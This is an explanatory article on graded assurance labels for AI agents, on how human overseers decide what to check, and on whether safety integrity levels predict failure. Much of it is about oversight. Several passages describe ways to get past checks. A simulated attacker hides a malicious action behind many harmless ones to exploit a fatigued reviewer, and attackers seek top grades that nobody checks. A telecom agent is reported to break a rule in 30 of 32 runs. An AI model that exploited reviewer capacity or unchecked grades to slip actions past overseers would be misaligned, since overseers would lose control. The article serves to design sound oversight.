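# Graded assurance labels and how human overseers act on them

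## What a graded assurance label says and what it asks of an overseer

A graded assurance label rates how well the evidence supports a stated claim about a system, on a scale of more than two steps. Engineers attach such labels to safety equipment, guideline writers to medical evidence, and rating agencies to bonds. More recently, software developers have attached them to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans actions and carries them out through other software. The overseer is the person who acts on the label and must accept, check, change or stop whatever it describes. Overseers rarely have time to check everything, so a grade is useful mainly for deciding what to check.

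Suppose an online retailer wants to put a customer-service agent to work, and a manager has to approve it. The agent can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. The manager receives a report with four claims:

- Proven: the written refund rules never permit a single refund of $500 or more.
- Enforced: the agent cannot issue a refund that the rules forbid.
- Unverified: the agent never discloses one customer's details to another.
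- Failed: the agent always looks up the order before it promises a refund.

The case is invented, but *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a system that could produce the first two verdicts for such an agent. A manager in a hurry will check only the other claims. Whether that is the right choice depends on what each word covers.

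### The four verdicts

"Proven" means that someone has derived the property from a formal model, a description exact enough for mathematics to apply. In AWS's system, developers write rules in Cedar, a language for stating who may do what, and a program turns the rules into formulas and analyzes all possible requests at once. This catches mistakes that people miss. In one of AWS's examples, a bulk-discount rule has an exception for limited-edition goods, and an editor narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter.

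The proof covers only the rules as written, so ten refunds of $499 would satisfy the retailer's proven claim. Text in ordinary language must also be translated into logic before it can be checked, and the translation can be wrong. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a service that tests a model's answers against a company's policy in this way. Language models translate the text, and then a solver checks the logic, a step that is mathematically sound. The service might still label a student's plan to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

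"Enforced" means that a mechanism blocks violations at run time. AWS puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway refuses every call that no rule permits. This is attractive because the manager does not have to trust the agent at all. But the guarantee holds only for calls that pass through the gateway, and only when blocking is switched on. AWS also offers a log-only mode, which records each decision but stops nothing. Huang (2026) adds in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that a gate can refuse an action but cannot cause one, so even in principle no gate can enforce "run a diagnostic after every repair".

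"Unverified" means that nobody has settled the claim, and it covers the widest range of situations of the four labels. Nobody may have looked, the evidence may have conflicted, or the checking tool may have crashed. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), a draft specification for checks on AI agents, distinguishes "indeterminate" from "not evaluated" and requires a further code when the verifier's own instrument failed. A universal claim also remains unverified after clean test results. Huang examined 456 recorded runs of a telecom support agent and found no breach of a rule allowing at most one tool call per message, but those runs covered only 114 distinct tasks. If the true violation rate per task were *p*, the chance of 114 clean tasks would be (1 − *p*)^114, and setting that to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* of about 2.6%. A manager would surely want to know whether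 an "unverified" claim has this kind of evidence behind it or none.

"Failed" means that a check found a violation. It is often the best-supported verdict on the page. As Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one authenticated exception contradicts a claim about every action, even if half the records are missing, whereas supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover every action and that each action conforms. In Zhao's example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. If the authorization server's log is complete, a single email that was confirmed in the agent's own chat window but has no matching approval on the server disproves the claim for the month. "Failed" does not show how often violations occur. The retailer's agent may skip the order lookup once in a million conversations or in half of them.

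### Why the four do not lie on one ruler

From best news to worst, the labels are "proven", "enforced", "unverified" and "failed". A "failed" label settles the matter about as firmly as a "proven" one. The most checking probably remains for "unverified", followed by "enforced", where somebody still has to confirm that no refund tool bypasses the gateway.

Working systems also differ in how they rank these labels. When an answer contains several claims, AWS's reasoning service reports the worst finding, and it ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than a contradiction. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite order, with "refuted" at the bottom and "unverified" above it. That order suits the paper's purpose of picking the best of five attempts at a task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others did not, a passing attempt came first or tied for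 first 30 times, against 24 for a verifier that used the same model and gave numerical scores. (Counting ties as wins favours a coarse scale.) An order that works for choosing among attempts may not work for approving a single system.

Huang's telecom data contain the clearest example of the difficulty. The agent, built on a model from early 2025, must not restore a phone line once the records show that the contract has ended. This rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. Huang then replayed the 30 offending calls through a gate, which refused them all. The rule is therefore labelled "failed" for the system without the gate and "enforced" for the system with it. But adding the gate creates a new system, and nobody had let the agent continue after a refusal. Huang therefore has no evidence on how the gated system handles the other nineteen rules, so their labels change to "unverified".

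Any verdict thus needs a scope: the claim, version, conditions and period for which it holds. "Our agent is safe" is inadequate because it gives no version, conditions or period. Zhao would have the auditor specify the policy version, the actions and dates, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule before reading any records.

### Severity, evidence and advice

The retailer's failed claim concerns a promise made too early, which may require an apology and a small refund. The unverified claim concerns a leak of personal data. Both verdicts describe only the evidence. They don't indicate how bad a failure would be or what the manager ought to do.

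| What the scale grades | A familiar scale | Its steps |
|---|---|---|
| How bad a failure would be | Severity of a software incident | critical, major, minor |
| How good the evidence is | Certainty of evidence in GRADE, a rating system for medical guidelines | high, moderate, low, very low |
| Which action to take | A stock analyst's rating | buy, hold, sell |

People easily confuse the different things that assurance labels grade. Safety integrity levels, the grades 1 to 4 in industrial safety standards, tie a target failure rate to a set of development methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit's findings, so an audit can have a high level even if it found serious problems.

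AWS's reasoning service gives advice alongside its evidence, recommending that a "valid" answer be served and an "invalid" one withheld. This is convenient, but the advice is the same whether a wrong answer would cause a late-homework penalty or the loss of a house. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard for how one computer establishes that another is in a trustworthy state, separates evidence from advice. The verifier issues a tier (affirming, warning, contraindicated or none), and the receiving party applies its own policy to allow or deny the connection. The draft includes a state in its list only if that state could change the receiving party's decision. This test is demanding, but it is a good one for any grading scale, because a grade that never changes what anyone does is of no practical use.

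### What people do with a verdict

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when a system gives a warning, from reliance, which is not acting or checking when it gives no warning or a favourable verdict. The manager complies by investigating the failed claim and relies by leaving the proven claim alone. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures compliance as the percentage of bags the screener rejects when the aid reports a target, and reliance as the percentage the screener passes when the aid reports none. The two can change independently. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review evidence that false alarms reduce compliance while missed events reduce reliance.

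Plain percentages have a flaw: a screener who would have passed the bag anyway counts as relying on the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, dealt with this by measuring people unaided first. Eighty students sorted products into intact and faulty by the length of bars on a screen, at first alone and then with a red or green cue. From each student's hit rate (faulty products rejected) and false-alarm rate (intact products rejected), the researchers computed two quantities, where *z* converts a proportion into standard-normal units:

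- the cut-off, *c* = −½ [*z*(false-alarm rate) + *z*(hit rate)], which is high when a person is reluctant to reject anything;
- the sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), which is high when a person can tell faulty from intact.

Compliance is then the drop in *c* after a red cue, and reliance is the rise in *c* after a green one, both relative to working alone. A label raises *d′* only if it helps people tell good from bad, whereas one that just makes them more or less willing to reject things changes *c*. Wiczorek and Meyer found that students underused an aid that was better than they were, while other students doing the same task used a worse aid that they should have ignored. Feedback after each decision reduced the underuse but not the overuse.

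An overseer over-trusts a grade when they check its claims less than its true error rate and the harm from an error warrant. High reliance alone does not establish over-trust. If one in ten thousand claims marked "proven" is wrong and each error costs twenty dollars, leaving them unchecked is sensible. Much of the research on AI advice instead scores each item separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, someone who accepts everything from a source that is right 999 times in a thousand over-relies the one time it is wrong. Counting such cases is useful, but it cannot establish whether the person's checking policy was bad.

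Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated verdict instead of looking for evidence oneself. Drnec and colleagues suggest that it may come from a preference for the least mental effort, and note that it grows under heavy workload. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this bias. According to Zhao, the requirement applies from December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

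How much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to how they use it. Drnec and colleagues cite operators who reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on a bad system anyway. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" but used it at two in the morning because nothing else was available. Stated attitudes and behaviour are still related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its advice, and Wiczorek and Meyer also found that trust rose with reliance. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire cannot replace observing what overseers check.

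### A question that experiments can answer

For the same checking effort, do overseers miss fewer errors with a graded label than with no label, a pass/fail label or the raw evidence?

Suppose an overseer has 100 claims, ten of them false, and time to check twenty. Checking at random will find two of the false claims on average and miss eight. If eight of the ten are among the twenty lowest-graded claims and the overseer checks those twenty, the overseer will miss only two. A pass/fail label that flagged the same twenty would work just as well, so the finer grades are useful only if they help with another decision, such as where to stop when there is time for ten checks or forty. The two remaining errors are among the higher-graded claims, which the overseer doesn't check. If those errors are especially harmful, counting misses will overstate the label's benefit, so a fair measure should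 weight each miss by the harm it causes.

The evidence would favour graded labels if overseers shifted their checks towards the weaker grades and either missed fewer errors, weighted by severity, for the same effort or missed no more for less effort. A rise in *d′* would also favour them. The evidence would count against graded labels if overseers missed errors under the top grade more often than with no label, and the gains at lower grades did not make up for the loss. If graded labels did no better than pass/fail labels, that would count against grading, but not against labels in general. A shift in *c* alone, or a rise in reported trust in the system, would not count either way.

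There is some reason to expect overseers to trust high grades too much. *Position* (2026), which argues that governments now demand safety claims nobody can fully verify, says that weak assurance methods are routinely treated as more conclusive than they are, but it offers no measurements of overseers to support this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which citations raised trust in an AI's answer even when the cited support was weak. A grade could plausibly have the same effect. Attempts to improve how people use AI advice have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and classed the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the results cover few, if any, people who approve systems for a living.

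## When a grade should change what an overseer does

Before anyone can say that an overseer checks too little, they need to know how much checking would be right. Suppose an item is faulty with probability *p*. A check costs *c* and finds a fraction *d* of faults, and every missed fault costs *L*. An overseer who leaves the item alone expects to lose *pL*. An overseer who checks it pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the check overlooks some faults. Checking is cheaper when

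*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *c*/(*dL*).

The right-hand side is the review threshold. A grade should change what the overseer does only if it moves *p* across that threshold.

Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, recounts that the quality expert W. E. Deming proposed this rule for factories in 1986, with *d* equal to 1. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the fraction defective exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise inspect none. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the same rule for users of weather forecasts, who should take precautions when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Richardson cites ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for winter road-gritting.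 So if the chance of a damaging frost is 10%, the orchard owner should act and the road crew should wait.

### When four grades beat two

Take an overseer who receives 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, with these invented figures:

| Grade | Items | Faulty | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Enforced | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Unverified | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| Failed | 50 | 31 | 62% |

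The tool that issues the grades makes mistakes in both directions, so a few proven items are faulty and 19 of the failed ones are sound. Let a check cost 1 and find 80% of faults. The total cost of checks and missed faults then depends on what the overseer checks and on how much a missed fault costs:

| What the overseer checks | Number of checks | Cost at *L* = 20 | Cost at *L* = 50 | Cost at *L* = 200 |
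|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Failed | 50 | 1,554 | 3,810 | 15,090 |
| Failed and unverified | 300 | 1,004 | 2,060 | 7,340 |
| Everything except proven | 600 | 1,064 | 1,760 | 5,240 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

At *L* = 20 the threshold is 1/(0.8 × 20), or 6.25%, so the overseer should check the failed and unverified items and leave the rest. This comes to 300 for the 300 checks, 324 for the fifth of the 81 faults in those two grades that checking misses, and 380 for the 19 faults among the unchecked items. The total is 1,004, compared with 1,400 for checking everything. A pass/fail label that passed the proven and enforced items and failed the others would lead to the same checks, so the finer grades add nothing here.

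The four grades change the overseer's best choice at *L* = 50, where the threshold for checking falls to 2.5%, between the fault rates of proven and enforced items. With only a pass/fail label, the 700 passed items have a combined fault rate of 2.7%, just over the threshold, so the overseer does best to check everything, at a total cost of 2,000. With four grades, the overseer can skip the proven items and reduce the total to 1,760. This saves 400 checks but lets through 3.2 faults that the checks would have found, which adds a cost of 160.

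At *L* = 200 the threshold is 0.625%, and even the proven items are worth checking, so the label should not change what the overseer does. An overseer who skips the proven items because they are proven incurs 5,240 instead of 5,000. This is over-trust, even though the grade is as accurate as it was at *L* = 50.

In this example the four grades do better than the pass/fail label when *L* is between 25 and 125, and again between about 2 and 6, where the overseer should check only the failed items. The comparison also depends a good deal on which grades count as a pass. If only the proven items passed, the label would do as well as the four grades at *L* = 50 and slightly worse at *L* = 20. If the unverified items passed too, the passed group would have a fault rate of 7.3%, and at *L* = 20 the overseer would go back to checking everything.

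An overseer whose cost-loss ratio never changes needs only two grades, provided the cutoff between them matches the overseer's own threshold for acting. Extra grades help mainly when the people who issue a label don't know what is at stake for the people who use it. In Richardson's forecast data, a yes/no forecast of rain five days ahead was worthless to users whose cost-loss ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6, while probability forecasts of the same event benefited a much wider range of users.

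Finer grades also help when the overseer has more than two options. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) gave doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the first, test between the two, and treat without testing above the second. An overseer could similarly reject the worst items unread. At *L* = 20, checking a failed item has an expected loss of 3.48, made up of 1 for the check and 2.48 for overlooked faults. Rejecting it unread wastes a sound item 38% of the time. If the loss from wasting a sound item is less than about 9, the overseer should reject every failed item unread.

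Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that the best policy for checking a language model's answers has this three-part form, as long as the scores from a quick first check are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. To be useful, the scores must also be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1. A label that gave each of the 1,000 items described above a 90% chance of being sound would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose among them. In the paper's Sudoku experiment, checking every step thoroughly gave 44.2% accuracy with 5.32 thorough checks per puzzle, while a version of the three-part policy reached 43.1% with 2.87. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick check's scores were less decisive, the saving in thorough checks was smaller and accuracy fell further.

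### Why the top grade needs random checks

Now suppose a software update introduces a translation bug, and 32 of the 400 items in the proven grade are faulty instead of 4. The fault rate is now 8%, above the 6.25% threshold for *L* = 20. Checking the grade would give a total loss of 528 (400 for the checks and 128 for overlooked faults), while leaving it unchecked would give 640. An overseer who still skips the grade therefore loses an extra 112 on every batch of 1,000 items. For an overseer with *L* = 50, who was also right to skip this grade when its fault rate was 1%, the extra loss is 880 per batch.

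Neither overseer will learn of the change from their own checks, because they never check a proven item. Computer scientists call this kind of problem "apple tasting", since one finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, even when some available rule fits the data perfectly, the best learner's mistakes on some problems grow with the square root of the number of items. In that case, this rate never occurs if the learner sees every true answer. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have their algorithm run the more demanding check on a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept. Without those checks, it could keep accepting wrong answers indefinitely without detecting the problem.

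If the overseer knew a grade's fault rate and the rate never changed, random checks would be a waste. Total cost would change linearly with the share of the grade checked, so checking either none or all of it would always be cheapest. Baudin gives the example of a car parts supplier that has sent a million parts with three defects and now delivers 1,000 a day. Inspecting 260 parts from a delivery raises the chance that the rest contains no defect only from 99.6% to 99.7%, which hardly justifies the work. But a single defect in a delivery is strong evidence that something has changed at the supplier, and Baudin would then inspect everything until the supplier had fixed the problem.

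In the 1,000-item example, suppose the overseer at *L* = 20 checks 40 randomly chosen proven items in each batch. At a 1% fault rate, these checks cost 40 and prevent losses of 6.4, a net cost of about 34 per batch. The overseer checks the whole grade whenever they find two or more faults in the sample. That happens in about 4% of batches at a 1% fault rate and about 73% at 8%, so the overseer would notice a rise to 8% within two batches about nine times in ten. If the bug went unnoticed for ten batches, it would cost 1,120, about as much as sampling 33 batches at the 1% rate.

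Sampling is much weaker for grades that stand for very low error rates. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves that the number of labelled examples needed to detect a miscalibration as large as the error rate is roughly one divided by that rate. An overseer would need something like 10,000 checks with known right answers to find out whether a grade really has one error in 10,000. A few dozen random checks will reveal a collapse to 8%, but not a tenfold rise in errors from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The system that issues the grades can't settle the question from its own outputs either. Wang points out that a well-calibrated system and a badly calibrated one can produce identical outputs and confidence scores, so telling them apart requires comparison with the right answers.

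Checking only the cases with doubtful grades can leave more errors than checking at random. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate what happens when nine AI agents vote on a yes/no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten they all rely on the same bad evidence, and then each is wrong 90% of the time. Unanimous votes, which would seem to deserve the top grade, are wrong 24% of the time in this model, about twice the error rate of majority verdicts overall. If about a quarter of the cases can be checked, checking the closest votes leaves 9.98% of verdicts wrong, random checks leave 9.41%, and a policy that starts with the unanimous votes leaves 6.73%. But if the bad evidence misleads each agent only 80% of the time, checking the closest votes leaves fewer errors than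 random checks. An overseer who never checked a unanimous vote could not tell which situation they were in.

Deliberate attacks are another reason to check some items with the top grade, because an attacker who knows that nobody checks them will try to obtain that grade. *Information weighted sampling* (2013), a paper on searching for rare items with security in mind, rules out any procedure that never inspects items below a cut-off.

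*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* notes that an inspector cannot rule out any item that has some chance of being the one they are looking for.

### From single claims to a whole report

Overseers often have to accept or reject a whole report, and a report is less likely to be fully correct than any single claim in it. If it makes twenty independent claims and each is 98% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so about a third of such reports contain at least one false claim. AWS's reasoning service gives an answer with several claims the grade of its worst claim. Grading the report this way would hide the added risk, because its worst claim is still 98% likely to hold. For the whole report to be 98% likely to hold, each claim would need to be about 99.9% likely.

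Suppose the retailer's manager approves an agent based on twenty such claims, and a mistaken approval costs 1,000 times as much as one check. One false claim is enough to make the approval a mistake, so catching one avoids most of that loss on average. A claim is then worth checking if its error probability exceeds about 0.2%, and the error probability of these claims is 2%, ten times that threshold.

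The steps of an AI agent's task combine in the same way, since an undetected error at one step can spoil the final result. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates how much work it takes to check each step and retry after every rejection. With a perfect checker and a 2% error rate, twenty steps would take an average of 20.4 attempts and as many checks, and no errors would remain. Real checkers are imperfect, but the calculation suggests that checking early takes little work when errors are rare and retrying is easy.

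The figure of 0.67 assumes that the claims fail independently. If they tend to fail together, perhaps because one faulty translation underlies them all, the chance that every claim in the report is true could be as high as 98%. If no two ever fail together, it is 60%. Even if all twenty claims are true, the system may not be safe. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that agents which pass their tests individually can still fail when they interact, and recommend testing the assembled system.

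### Reviewers who tire

The calculations so far assume that *d* stays at 0.8 however many items the overseer checks. Real reviewers have limited attention, and a longer queue leaves less of it for each item. Suppose that at *L* = 50 the overseer adds the enforced items to the queue, going from 300 checks to 600, and that this lowers *d* from 0.8 to 0.6 for every item. The 600 checks find about 58 faults, whereas the 300 found about 65, and the total cost rises from 2,060 to 2,720. The larger queue is worthwhile only if *d* stays above about 0.74. The review threshold doesn't reflect this because it includes the time a check takes but not its effect on all the other checks.

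*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the review of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. The reviewer is perfect up to a fixed number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, each review lowers its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when every action went to the reviewer, and 42% got through at the best setting, which sent 64% of actions to the reviewer. With a capacity of 50, the figures were 39% and 22%.

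No human reviewers took part in the simulation. Turan chose the shape of the decline and acknowledges that the harm from excessive review follows from that choice. The simulation still shows how an attacker might exploit a tired reviewer. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

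Other models of limited capacity support a similar conclusion. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a system to decide which cases to hand to a person, based partly on how much work that person has already done. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) considers an inspector who can check only a fixed number of transactions as they arrive. If the threshold is too low, the inspector uses up the checks early and has none left for riskier transactions later. Under a fixed budget, *c*/(*dL*) is therefore only a minimum, and the overseer may have to set the working threshold well above it.

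An organisation can measure *d* for its own reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the queue and comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what they catch when they have ample time. They also suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer, and slowing the agents or adding reviewers when the queue exceeds it.

### Where the model is likely to fail

The example assigns every missed fault the same loss, *L*, but real faults differ in severity. If twenty of the proven items had *L* = 1,000, checking each one would prevent an expected loss of 8 at a cost of 1, so the overseer should check those twenty and still skip the other 380. The overseer should rank items by *p* times *L*, which a grade for evidence alone doesn't provide. *L* is also hard to estimate. Baudin notes that most of it is damage to a firm's reputation, and an overseer who fears blame may use a different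 figure from the one the public would choose. Richardson points out that the model also assumes only average cost matters. An organisation that could not survive one large loss should therefore check more than the formula implies.

Checks can also vary in depth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the chance of catching an error depend on the reviewer's effort, so *c* and *d* move together. *Semantic Signal-Assisted Inspection and Recovery Allocation in Reverse Logistics* (2026) describes a system for returned goods that uses a quality score to choose between no inspection, a quick test and a full inspection. Having a choice of depth strengthens the case for finer grades. If a quick check costs 0.3 and finds 40% of faults, its threshold at *L* = 20 is 3.75%. The enforced items, at 5%, are then worth a quick check, but the proven ones still are not. The total cost falls from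 1,004 to 974. An overseer with only the pass/fail label would miss this saving, because the passed group's fault rate of 2.7% is below the threshold.

Reviewers sometimes reject sound items, and the model leaves out these errors. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of sound items and each wrong rejection causes a loss of 20, the threshold at *L* = 20 rises from 6.25% to about 8.5%.

Items within a grade also differ. The enforced grade's 5% could be an average of 150 items at 1% and 150 at 9%, and at *L* = 20 the second group is worth checking. An overseer who knows which items are in that group, perhaps because those items' tools can bypass the gateway, should use that knowledge as well as the grade. More grades would help up to a point. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026), on monitoring AI systems that judge other models' answers, advises against collapsing grades to pass/fail and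 finds that three grades are enough for its purpose under a simple statistical model. It adds that every finite scale hides some changes within a grade.

The calculation describes what an overseer should do, but people may act differently. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that many people in alarm experiments respond to roughly the share of alarms they believe to be true. When they cannot check the alarms, responding to all or none would be better.

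Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that the overseer knows each grade's fault rate, which is needed to compare the grade with the threshold. The labels "proven" and "enforced" don't include one. Safety integrity levels are among the few graded labels that come with a target failure rate.

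## Whether safety integrity levels predict failure

Safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment in any industry. A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one safety function, such as the automatic trip that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It sets a limit on how often that function may fail dangerously. If the levels predicted real failure rates, an overseer could compare them directly with a review threshold.

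### From a hazard to a level

Engineers first estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety function. Suppose a reactor's ordinary controls would let the pressure pass the safe limit about once in ten years, and the vessel would then burst. If the company will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years, the safety function may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That is a probability of 0.0002, which falls in the band for SIL 3.

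| Level | Low demand: chance of failure each time the function is needed | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The low-demand column is for functions that the plant needs at most once a year, like the trip. The other column is for functions that work often or all the time, like railway signalling. Redmill (2000) explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly that many hours. A SIL 4 function in continuous use is allowed to fail dangerously once in about 11,000 years at the lenient end of its band and about 114,000 years at the strict end.

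The level then determines how the developers must work. SIL 1 requires what Redmill calls basic sound engineering, including a quality system, documented decisions, thorough testing and independent assessment. Each higher level adds more rigour, and tables in the standard list techniques suited to each. Redmill draws the whole process as a bowtie, in which a long risk analysis narrows to a single number, which then widens into a long list of methods.

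The standard relies on methods because engineers have no accepted way to calculate from a design how often software will fail. They can measure how fast hardware parts wear out, but software fails whenever circumstances expose a design mistake that was there from the start. Engineers call these systematic failures.

### One label with two meanings

A SIL therefore specifies both a failure rate and a set of methods. In *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) argues that the link between them has no technical basis. At best, the methods might achieve the rate on average. In the draft third edition of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, IEC (2025) acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but still allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the function achieves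 its target.

Bishop tested the link between SIL and failure rate on a real project that had followed the methods for SIL 1, with 200,000 lines of new code. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend in discoveries suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained. Bishop then calculated the worst-case failure rate as *N*/(e*T*), where *N* is the number of faults remaining after *T* hours of realistic testing and e is 2.718. The formula assumes that the developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. With one or two dangerous faults remaining after 1,060 hours of testing, the worst case is one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

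The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the formula was probably too pessimistic. But even Bishop's most generous estimate, which he calls unjustified, was 14,000 hours. The system was still safe enough for its purpose, because safeguards outside the software limited the harm from a failure.

Program size weakens the link further. A list of methods that takes no account of length can't correspond to one failure rate, because developers who leave three faults per thousand lines will leave three in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program. Bishop calculates that the same SIL 1 methods would probably have met the SIL 1 rate if the program had been 10,000 lines long.

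Redmill lists about a dozen misuses of SILs, several of which come from forgetting what a SIL covers. Suppliers advertise "a SIL 3 pump", although a level belongs to a function in a particular plant. Engineers reuse a system in a new application that calls for the same level, without checking that the new application needs the same properties. An emergency communications link can tolerate frequent failures if each is short, but a SIL concerns how often failures happen, not how long they last. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing after a momentary loss of power. It took about an hour to restart, during which controllers could reach pilots only through an antiquated radio system.

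People also misuse the number itself. Some suppliers estimate a failure rate, look up the matching level and claim it without following the methods. Others count every failure against the limits in IEC 61508, which apply only to dangerous ones, and so spend more than they need to. Someone once told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". A British defence standard allowed some combinations of this kind under strict rules about independence, but IEC 61508 did not. The meaning of "SIL 3" also depends on the standard. The defence standard based its levels partly on the severity of an accident, while a guideline for car software based them on how hard the car would be to control.

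Redmill also warns that a safety system can create hazards. A fire suppression system that goes off by mistake may suffocate people in the room, and analysts who consider only its failure to act will miss this.

According to IEC (2026), the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" its development achieved, which addresses part of the confusion. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

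### How much testing each level would take

Developers could avoid the problem by measuring the failure rate directly. As with Huang's 114 clean telecom tasks, testers can be 95% confident that a trip fails on no more than a fraction *p* of demands once (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 5%, where *n* is the number of clean tests. For small *p*, that requires *n* to be about 3/*p*, since the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. The same formula works for hours. For the lenient end of each band, it gives:

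| Level | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | Years for one unit running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a similar table from an annex to the standard. The table's figures for 95% confidence are ten times larger because they correspond to the strict end of each band. If one test fails and the testers leave the software unchanged, the number of tests required rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. If they fix the fault, they have a new version and must start testing again.

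Testing can practically check targets for failures per demand up to SIL 3, provided a test rig can generate realistic demands. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the software of the main protection system had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. The target could be this modest because the plant also had a hard-wired backup.

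For systems in continuous use, testing before they enter service is unlikely to demonstrate even the lowest level, SIL 1. Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, estimated that "even heroic amounts of testing" are unlikely to demonstrate a rate better than one failure in 10,000 hours with 99% confidence. Demonstrating that rate would take about 46,000 failure-free hours, or five years, and SIL 1 requires a rate ten times lower. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and extended it to designs in which separately written programs back each other up.

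Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce the 34,000 years of testing for SIL 4 to 34 years. But Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies running for an hour each provide no evidence that any copy will last two hours.

### The record in service

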